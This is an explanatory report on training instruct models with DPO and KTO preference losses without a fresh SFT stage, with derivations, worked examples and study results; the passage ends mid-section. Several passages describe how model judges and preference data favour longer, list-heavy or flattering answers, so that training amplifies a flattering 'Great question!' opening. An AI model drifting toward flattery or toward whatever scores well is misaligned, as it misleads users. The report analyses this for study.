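# Preference training of instruction-tuned models without a supervised fine-tuning stage: DPO, KTO and RPO

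## What does it mean to align an instruction-tuned model without supervised fine-tuning?

Companies that release large language models often publish both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruct model, which the developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers who want to bring an instruct model closer to their own users' preferences (the usual sense of "align" in this literature) often train it directly on judgements of answers, such as "this reply is better than that one", without any further training on example answers. Researchers call this alignment without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The phrase is accurate for this later training but misleading about the model, which in most cases went through a good deal of SFT before its release.

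### From predicting text to preferring answers

From here on, this report uses one example, in which a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge and gets two answers. Answer A is short and correct: "Starch in bread hardens into crystals as it ages, and this happens fastest at fridge temperatures. Freeze the loaf instead." Answer B is longer, friendlier and wrong: "Great question! Fridges are very dry, so the bread loses its water and goes hard. There are many ways to keep bread fresh, and good storage is important."

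In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A base model given the bread question may answer it, or it may continue with four more kitchen questions, since web pages that contain one such question often contain others. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked the base model LLaMA-13B about central-bank bond purchases and then asked for three examples of the effect on daily life. The model produced three variations on "increasing the money supply".

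In SFT, the trainer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce them. For a prompt *x* and an example answer *y* made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Lowering this loss makes the example answer more probable, token by token. If the data contain answer A, the model becomes more likely to write A and things like it. Answer B appears nowhere in the data, so nothing in the loss marks it as worse than any other text.

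Preference training uses the judgement itself: here is the prompt, here are A and B, and A is better. The older way of doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The trainer samples two answers per prompt from the SFT model and asks people to pick one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

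$$p(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a lead of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time. In the last step the trainer uses reinforcement learning to raise the average score of the answers that the model writes. DPO, KTO and the methods called RPO, which have a section each below, dispense with this reinforcement-learning loop.

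### The reference model and the KL penalty

Maximising the reward score alone causes problems. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *KTO* that it can make the model's output ungrammatical. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward model is only accurate for answers like those it learned from, and that the trained model may collapse onto a single high-scoring reply. If the human judges liked answers that open with "Great question!", a model trained only to maximise the score would open every answer that way.

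So the trainer keeps a frozen copy of the starting point, the reference model, and charges the model in training (the policy) for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over answers that the policy generates. An answer's log-ratio is the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Suppose that training raises answer A from one chance in a million to one in a thousand. Its log-ratio is then the natural log of 1,000, about 6.9. With beta at 0.1, a score advantage of 0.69 over the alternatives is enough to justify that increase. With beta at 0.5, the advantage must be about 3.5, so a higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

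In the standard recipe, preference training starts from the SFT model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe SFT as the stage that establishes instruction following so that preference learning can build on it. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how post-training shapes a model's values, gives stability and overall performance as the reasons for this order. SFT also matters because the preference pairs often come from sampling the model, and a model that replies to a question about bread with more questions produces two useless answers to compare. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making one by running SFT on the preferred answers in the preference data.

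When preference training starts from an instruct model, that model serves as the reference, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the developer's finished assistant, including its tone, refusals and mistakes. The penalty is much less useful when training starts from a base model, because it then keeps the policy close to a text predictor.

### Four routes

The order of stages and the choice of starting model give four combinations.

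| Route | Start | What the adapter runs | Reference model | Whose SFT is in the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training on a base model | Base | Preference training | The base model | Nobody's |
| SFT-first from a base model | Base | SFT, then preference training | The adapter's SFT model | The adapter's |
| No-SFT route | Instruct | Preference training | The instruct model | The developer's |
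| SFT-first from an instruct model | Instruct | SFT, then preference training | The adapter's SFT model | The developer's and the adapter's |

All four combinations are used in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend settings for Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, each with KTO alone and with SFT before KTO. Skipping SFT is routine in research on new training methods. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) run a "Base" setup, in which they do their own SFT on public data, and an "Instruct" setup, in which they apply preference training directly to the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Mistral-7B-Instruct. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which tests a different choice of reference model, also uses released instruct models as its SFT models. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe the same arrangement as using an instruction-tuned model without SFT.

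The developer may already have done much more than SFT. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral trained the instruct versions of a family of small models. Mistral first ran SFT, with its larger Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher. It then ran an online form of DPO, in which the model being trained wrote two answers to each prompt and a reward model ranked them. Somebody who downloads the result and trains it with DPO "without SFT" is giving it at least a second round of preference training, on top of Mistral's SFT. People outside the developer often can't tell what training a model has already had. Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know whether their instruct checkpoints had only SFT or full RLHF, and they call them SFT models for simplicity.

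"You can skip SFT" covers two claims of very different strength, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For a base model, it means that judgements of answers can by themselves turn a text predictor into an assistant. For an instruct model, it means that the developer's SFT was good enough and more SFT adds little. The best-known version, from Ethayarajh and colleagues, is about sufficiently good pretrained models.

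### Why people skip the second SFT

Some adapters have no example answers to train on. A company may, for instance, have only a log of which replies its users liked. Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In the bread example, someone with a reference book can pick A over B in a minute, but writing A requires someone who can explain starch. Whether this reason applies depends on the adapter's situation. Ethayarajh and colleagues call preference pairs scarce and expensive, and Saeidi and colleagues think SFT is preferable in most cases because preference sets are so hard to prepare. Meng and colleagues avoided both problems in their Instruct setup by having the instruct model write five answers to each prompt and a small scoring model pick the best and the worst. This requires no human annotators, but it trains the adapter's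 model towards whatever the scoring model rates highly.

Skipping supervised fine-tuning is useful in itself because it removes the need for one dataset and one training run. It saves less work than this suggests, though, since Meng and colleagues found that all the preference methods they tried need careful tuning of their own.

A stronger reason is that outsiders cannot repeat what the developer did. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that the main open models are released without their SFT data, so people adapting them use public datasets instead. They tested the effect by training Llama-3-70B-Instruct on mixtures of 17% medical questions and 83% general-purpose examples from one of eight public SFT datasets. With all eight, the model's average over four general benchmarks fell, from 39.0 to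 between 35.9 and 38.8. Most of the decline was in mathematics, where the worst mixture lowered the score on hard competition problems from 23.3 to 15.4. Instruction-following scores rose with seven of the eight. These results cover only one model, and the smallest drop in the average, 0.2 points, may well be noise. When Ding and Wang instead had the instruct model generate prompts resembling its own training data, and added good answers, the average held at 39.2.

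The last reason is fear of catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning makes a model worse at things it already does well. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were trained from and found that scores on general abilities had dropped by 33.2 points on average. One model, fine-tuned to estimate the nutritional content of meals, responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate count. But these models were fine-tuned for narrow tasks in maths, code and nutrition. The SFT that usually precedes preference training uses broad chat data, and there is no reason to expect a loss of that size from it.

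How much a model forgets during SFT depends on the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools under two settings. The one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. Someone who tunes only for the new task will tend to choose the other setting, which causes more forgetting. The fear of forgetting is therefore reasonable given how people commonly run SFT, but it is a weaker argument against SFT itself. Preference training also changes the weights, so skipping SFT does not remove the risk.

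### How the studies measure success

Five measures recur in the comparisons of these routes.

- Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer, so 50% means parity with that baseline and the figure means little without knowing what the baseline was.
- MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to coding, and a strong model such as GPT-4 usually grades the answers on a scale of 1 to 10.
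- Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 is a win rate over 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, after a statistical correction that estimates the result if both answers had been equally long.
- GSM8K is a set of school-level maths word problems, scored on the final answer.
- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats falsehoods that many people believe.

In tests by Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-8B scored 6.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 after SFT on a public chat dataset, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% with only Meta's own training. That gap is a good part of why people who adapt models prefer to start from the instruct model.

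The model judges behind the first three measures favour certain styles and lengths, regardless of content. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one GPT-4 model's uncorrected win rate rose from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be as detailed as possible. The correction narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by restating their numbered lists in other words, and two of three judges, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, preferred the padded version 91% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. GPT-4 was less reliable about order, giving a consistent verdict only 65% of the time when the researchers swapped two very similar answers. These judges date from 2023, and newer ones may do better, but even in 2023 GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often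 as the humans agreed with each other.

Such a judge might well pick answer B, which is longer and more cordial. The risk is greatest for preference-trained models, because their training data often come from similar judges. The length correction also doesn't remove other biases, such as the preference for lists that Dubois and colleagues mention. A model that has only learned to write more lists can therefore score higher on AlpacaEval 2, but not on GSM8K or the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which are scored against an answer key.

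## How does DPO learn from pairs of answers?

Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to achieve the same result as RLHF in a single training run, without a separate reward model. It works because the best policy for any reward has a known formula, which the trainer can rearrange to compute a reward from the language model itself.

### From the reward objective to the loss

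The derivation starts from RLHF's KL-penalised objective. With the penalty written out as an average log-ratio, the objective for one prompt *x* is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward then fits inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

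The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not add up to 1. Its total over all possible answers is *Z*(*x*), and dividing by that total gives a proper distribution, π\*. The expression to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log *Z*(*x*). The policy has no influence on log *Z*(*x*), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\* itself:

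$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose A and B were the only possible answers to the bread question. The reference model wrote A 20% of the time, and A's reward was 0.3 higher than B's. With beta at 0.1, the odds of A go up by a factor of e³, about 20, and the best policy writes A 83% of the time. With beta at 0.5, the factor is 1.8 and A's share rises to 31%.

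Nobody can use this formula directly on a real model, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ different answers of 50 tokens. But solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is beta times the log-ratio, which is easy to compute. The second is intractable, but it depends only on the prompt. The formula that turns a lead in reward into a win probability (the Bradley–Terry model) needs only the difference between two rewards. A and B answer the same prompt, so β log *Z*(*x*) appears in both rewards and cancels:

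$$p(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

This is why DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. With answers to different prompts, two different values of *Z* would be left over. (KTO, which the next section covers, can split such pairs up.)

The prompt-only term can be dropped without losing anything, because adding 5 points to the reward of every answer to the bread question would change neither which answer people prefer nor which policy is best. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, exactly one of the rewards that differ only by such a term has the form beta times a log-ratio.

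The last step is to put the model in training, π_θ, in place of π\* and adjust its weights so that the recorded judgements become as probable as possible. With *y*_w for the preferred answer, *y*_l for the rejected one, and *h*_w and *h*_l for their log-ratios, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

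Beta times the log-ratio now serves as the reward, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Computing the loss for a pair requires the log-probability of each answer under both the policy and the reference model. Each log-probability is normally a sum over the answer's tokens, so small changes per token can add up to a large log-ratio for a long answer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a popular open-source implementation, lists a variant that divides by the number of tokens to counter this length bias.

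### A worked example

Take answers A and B with beta at 0.1. The margin is beta times the difference between the two log-ratios.

| Case | Log-ratio of A (preferred) | Log-ratio of B (rejected) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A up, B down | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Both down | −5 | −8 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Wrong way round | −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.854 |

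At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both log-ratios are zero, the implied chance that A wins is one half, and the loss is log 2. In the second row, training has made A about 7 times more probable than at the start and B about a third as probable, as most people would expect. In the third row, A is 148 times less probable than at the start, and B nearly 3,000 times less. The loss is the same as in the second row because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

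The third row, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely, is a real possibility that researchers call likelihood displacement (see the section on failures). Hugging Face says that DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected answers less likely rather than preferred ones more likely. Neither the average margin nor the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward would distinguish the second row from the third, but the average log-probability of the preferred answers would. Hugging Face's software logs all three.

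Beta controls how far apart the two answers' log-ratios must move before the loss flattens out. For the implied chance that A wins to reach 90%, A's log-ratio must be 22 above B's when beta is 0.1, but only 4.4 above when beta is 0.5. A high beta therefore keeps the policy near the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) give the usual range as 0.03 to 0.1.

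Values of beta this low magnify slight preferences in the judgements. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they open with "Great question!", and judges pick the one with that opening 69% of the time. That corresponds to a reward lead of 0.8. With beta at 0.1, the policy that minimises the loss has log-odds 8 higher for the flattering opening, so a model that used it once in 100 answers would use it in 97. Training usually stops well before the minimum, but it still makes the opening more common.

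### What each training step does

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. Writing *r̂* for the implicit reward, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

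The second bracket contains two terms, one that raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and one that lowers that of the rejected answer. Both terms change the same weights, and the two answers share many words, so the combined step does not always change each answer's log-probability in the intended direction.

The factor in front, σ(*r̂*(*x*, *y*_l) − *r̂*(*x*, *y*_w)), scales both pushes. It is the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is preferred to the chosen one. It equals 0.5 at the start, 0.43 in the second and third rows of the table, and 0.57 in the last row, where the order is wrong. The factor shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little to the gradient.

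Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, an older method that lacks this factor. It raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's at constant strength. On summaries of Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce its loss by lowering the rejected answer's log-probability further.

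### Where the derivation is only approximate

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO against PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm usually used in RLHF. In one test the models completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. In another test the models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, but the results suggest that DPO optimizes the RLHF objective in practice.

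The algebra guarantees this only for a policy that can represent any distribution over answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that no real network can, because it has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and answer. The paper constructs a model with one adjustable number and three possible answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Raising the first answer's probability in this model necessarily lowers the second's. If most of the comparisons set the first answer against the third, DPO raises the first answer's probability, which makes the second, the best answer, less likely and drops the average reward below that of the reference model. This happens even though every judgement follows the true rewards. RLHF run to its optimum would never lower the average reward.

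The example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common, because a network with billions of weights is much less constrained than a model with one. In practice, even if all the labels are right, the result depends on which pairs are in the data and how many there are of each kind.

### What a pair contains and where pairs come from

A DPO record contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Hugging Face's example has the prompt "The sky is", with "blue" preferred and "green" rejected. The record has no score, so the data doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is, or whether it is good at all. If both answers were wrong, the annotator would still have to pick one, and DPO would raise its probability relative to the other.

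Such judgements originally came from people. Rafailov and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 dialogues that each end with two model-written replies and a label showing which one a person preferred. Human labels are noisy when the answers are close in quality. In a check on the summarisation results, two people agreed on the better summary 65% of the time when comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's best, and 87% of the time when one set was clearly worse.

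Many developers now let a model do the judging. For LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, describe a typical procedure:

1. They sampled four answers to each prompt from their own SFT model.
2. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness.
3. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
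4. They kept the pair only if the top score was above 6, the gap was at least 2, and neither answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

The scores were used only to choose and filter the pairs, not in DPO itself. The length limit keeps the policy from simply learning to write longer answers. On safety prompts, the judge used a 1-to-5 scale with looser thresholds.

Other teams vary the sampling and the judge. *BEACON* (2025) starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its baseline samples 16 answers per prompt and uses a reward model to pair the best with the worst. In online DPO, the current policy generates the answer pairs during training. In the version that *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests, one language model judges only which of two answers is better, and a different model evaluates the final policy.

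When answers are either right or wrong, a program can label them. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface from images taken before and after each action. The researchers sampled five responses per input and paired those with the correct verdict against those with the wrong one. They got 559 pairs from 880 inputs, because an input yields no pairs when all its usable responses give the same verdict. If a response reaches the correct verdict through faulty reasoning, DPO reinforces that reasoning too.

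The easiest way to build preference pairs is to pair an answer from a strong model with one from a weaker model and always prefer the strong model's. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) compares this method with the alternatives, starting from released chat and instruct models with no further SFT. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
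|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Best and worst of five from the model itself | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Best and worst of five from Gemma-2-9B-IT | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Best and worst of five from Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral, reward model chooses | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| The same answers, Gemma's always preferred | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The fixed rule left the Llama-3.2 model worse than before. The reward model had picked Gemma's answer in only about 70% of pairs, so the rule mislabels the other 30% by the reward model's standard. With a fixed rule, the policy also learns every consistent difference between the two sources. Gemma used more emojis, and that difference showed up in the trained models' answers. Some of the advantage of same-source pairs may come from selection, because Huang and Goyal picked each of those pairs from five samples but took only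 one sample from each model for the mixed pairs.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the preferred or the rejected answer matters more in DPO. They began with an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B that scored 12.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. When the rejected answer was always the worst available, improving the preferred answer from low quality to the best raised the score after DPO from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred answer was always the best, changing the rejected answer from high quality to the worst raised the score only from 33.6% to 36.5%. They also show that when the preferred answers are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, DPO with a small beta nearly reduces to SFT on the preferred answers. Plain SFT on those answers scored 35.8%, and this form of DPO scored 37.6%. Someone who skips SFT but runs DPO on a stronger model's answers may therefore be doing something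 close to SFT anyway.

Quality matters, but the answers also have to be ones that the policy might plausibly write. Llama-2-7B-Chat gained much more from its own answers than from those of Gemma-2-9B-IT, which were presumably better. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the policy could have written the answers when they recommend sampling both from the reference model. Training an instruct model on a public preference dataset departs from that assumption.

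### When the reference is an instruct model

The loss formula is the same for every reference model, but when the reference is an instruct model, a log-ratio of zero means the policy and the developer's released assistant are equally likely to give the answer.

People adapting a model often get this reference by default. If the user names no reference model, Hugging Face's software uses the model as it was before DPO, and one of its examples starts from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) named no reference in its DPO configurations for Llama-3.1-8B, so the software used a copy of the SFT model in runs that began with SFT and a copy of the base model in runs without it. Adding an SFT stage before DPO on an instruct model therefore makes the new SFT model the reference, in place of the developer's model. If that stage damages the model's mathematics, the reference has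 the same damage, and the DPO penalty favours keeping it.

Because every pair starts with a margin of zero, DPO also ignores how strongly the instruct model already prefers one answer. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) splits the margin into the policy's own log-odds of A over B and a fixed offset from the reference model. If the instruct model already gives A 1,000 times the probability of B, the pair still starts with a loss of 0.693 and gets the same weight in the first step as any other pair. If B is 1,000 times more probable than A, the change in the second row of the first table raises the probability of A relative to B by a factor of 20. The pair then counts as correct in the training log, although the policy is still 50 times more likely to write B.

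Using the developer's model as the reference can hinder someone who wants to change the model a lot. *Pre-DPO* argues that a reference identical to the starting model increasingly holds the policy back as training goes on. It proposes training once, using the resulting model as the reference, and then training again from the original starting model.

DPO protects the developer's work in an instruction-tuned model less than the RLHF objective suggests. The KL penalty in that objective averages over everything the policy might write, whereas DPO computes log-ratios only for the answers in its pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a three-answer example in which DPO minimises its loss while moving 90% of the probability to an answer that the reference model never gives. The section on failures discusses this danger.

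## How does KTO learn from single answers marked good or bad?

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but a deployed assistant usually gives only one. If a user clicks thumbs-down, the developer learns that the answer was bad but has no other answer to compare it with. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, trains directly on such records, each containing a prompt, one answer and a label of desirable or undesirable. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh argues that every company already has such data, because it can label a customer conversation by whether it ended in a sale. That label is easy to collect but crude, since a good answer often doesn't lead to a sale.

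### The loss, term by term

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses. In this theory, people measure an outcome against a reference point, and each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losses also matter more to them than gains of the same size, 2.25 times as much for the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money gambles.

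KTO applies a value function of this kind to the log-ratio of an answer, *h*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The reference point *z*₀ is the KL divergence that appears in the RLHF objective, which is the average log-ratio of answers sampled from the policy. A desirable answer gains value as its log-ratio rises above *z*₀, and an undesirable one gains value as its log-ratio falls below *z*₀.

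The logistic function σ flattens out in both directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues use it because the curve in the original theory made training numerically unstable. A higher beta makes σ flatten sooner, with much the same effect as in DPO. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and both are 1 by default. The λ_y at the front of the loss is λ_D for a desirable answer and λ_U for an undesirable one, and it only keeps the loss from going negative.

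Subtracting *z*₀ also cancels the prompt-only term log *Z*(*x*), as pairing does in DPO. Under the best policy, an answer's log-ratio equals its reward divided by beta, minus log *Z*(*x*). The average log-ratio for that prompt contains the same term, so subtracting the average leaves the answer's reward minus the average reward of the policy's own answers, all divided by beta. KTO therefore compares answer B with what the model would typically have written, and doesn't need answer A. The cancellation is exact only when *z*₀ is specific to the prompt, and in practice *z*₀ is not.

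### The bread example again

This example uses the log-ratios from the DPO section, +2 for answer A and −1 for answer B, with beta at 0.1, *z*₀ at 0.5 and both weights at 1. A's log-ratio is 1.5 above the reference point, so its value is σ(0.15), or 0.537, and its loss is 0.463. B's log-ratio is 1.5 below the reference point, where an undesirable answer should be, so B has the same value and loss.

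| Case | Log-ratio of A (desirable) | Log-ratio of B (undesirable) | *z*₀ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A up, B down | +2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| Both down | −5 | −8 | 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.299 |
| Wrong way round | −1 | +2 | 0.5 | 0.537 | 0.537 |

DPO cannot distinguish "A up, B down" from "Both down". KTO's average loss barely distinguishes them either (0.463 against 0.467), but the two terms are separate, and when both answers fall, the loss on A is higher than at the start. The gradient shows why this matters. With *z* for *h* − *z*₀, and *s* equal to +1 for a desirable answer and −1 for an undesirable one, it is

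$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,s\,\lambda_y\,\beta\;\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The factor σ(1 − σ) peaks at 0.25 when the answer is at the reference point. For A at −5 it is 0.232, so training still pushes A up at 93% of full strength, however far B has dropped, though the push on B can also lower A. DPO stops pushing A up once B is far enough below it.

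### Estimating the reference point

An exact *z*₀ would require sampling fresh answers from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues use a shortcut. They pair each prompt in a small batch with the answer from the next example and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\Big)$$

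KTO estimates one reference point for the whole batch by pairing questions with answers to other questions and averaging the log-ratios. For example, the bread question might be paired with an answer about renewing a passport. KTO doesn't average over the correctly matched answers because people often picked those for being notably good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unrepresentative.

The mismatched average, *z*₀, rises when training has made a kind of text more probable regardless of the question. If the policy started telling everyone to freeze the loaf, A's log-ratio would go up, but so would *z*₀, and the loss on A would fall less. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this forces the model to learn exactly what makes an answer good. The effect is indirect, though, because they pass no gradient through *z*₀, so it only changes where each example sits on the curve.

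Trainers can skip estimating *z*₀ if they have just run SFT on the same desirable answers and use the SFT model as the reference. The estimate soon approaches zero in that case, and fixing *z*₀ at zero saves a pass through the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the estimate is necessary when no SFT came first or when it used other data. That includes KTO on a base model without SFT and most cases where someone adapts an instruct model, because the developer's SFT examples are not that person's desirable answers.

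In their own test, removing *z*₀ lowered the score on GSM8K from 53.5 to 49.5 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 49.0. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, found a larger effect. They applied KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Using the plain batch average as the reference point raised the win rate against the starting model by 5.3 to 9.3 points compared with using no reference point. Such models give only noisy estimates of an answer's probability, so centring the log-ratios may matter more for them than for left-to-right models.

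### Turning feedback into labels

KTO can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks directly. Preference pairs have to be split into single answers, with the preferred answer marked desirable and the rejected one undesirable, so *n* pairs become 2*n* examples. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* does this automatically. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind this labeling naive, because it treats the better answer in a pair as a good one.

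For ratings, they suggest treating answers that score above a threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable, with extra weight for extreme scores. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) set a strict threshold for UltraFeedback, a public set of scored answers, counting only the top helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up.

In a set of pairs, every prompt has one good and one bad answer, but with single labels the good and bad answers may come from different kinds of prompts. For example, a deployed model that writes well and codes badly will get its thumbs-up on writing and its thumbs-down on code, and KTO may then make code less likely in general. Jung and colleagues tested this by taking desirable answers from chat prompts and undesirable ones from prompts for standard language tasks, with only a quarter of the data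 from prompts that had both. The KTO model ended up worse on the language tasks than the SFT model it started from. In a test closer to real use, they built three datasets by labelling all of one chat model's answers by the threshold. KTO failed to align StableLM-2-1.6B on two of them, and they suggest that KTO may need a stronger model to cope with the mismatch. They were proposing a rival method, which gives a thumbs-down example more weight when its prompt resembles those that earned thumbs-up. Even so, anyone who plans to train on user clicks should first check whether the two labels cover similar prompts.

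The labels are also rarely equal in number. With *n*_D desirable and *n*_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights such that

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

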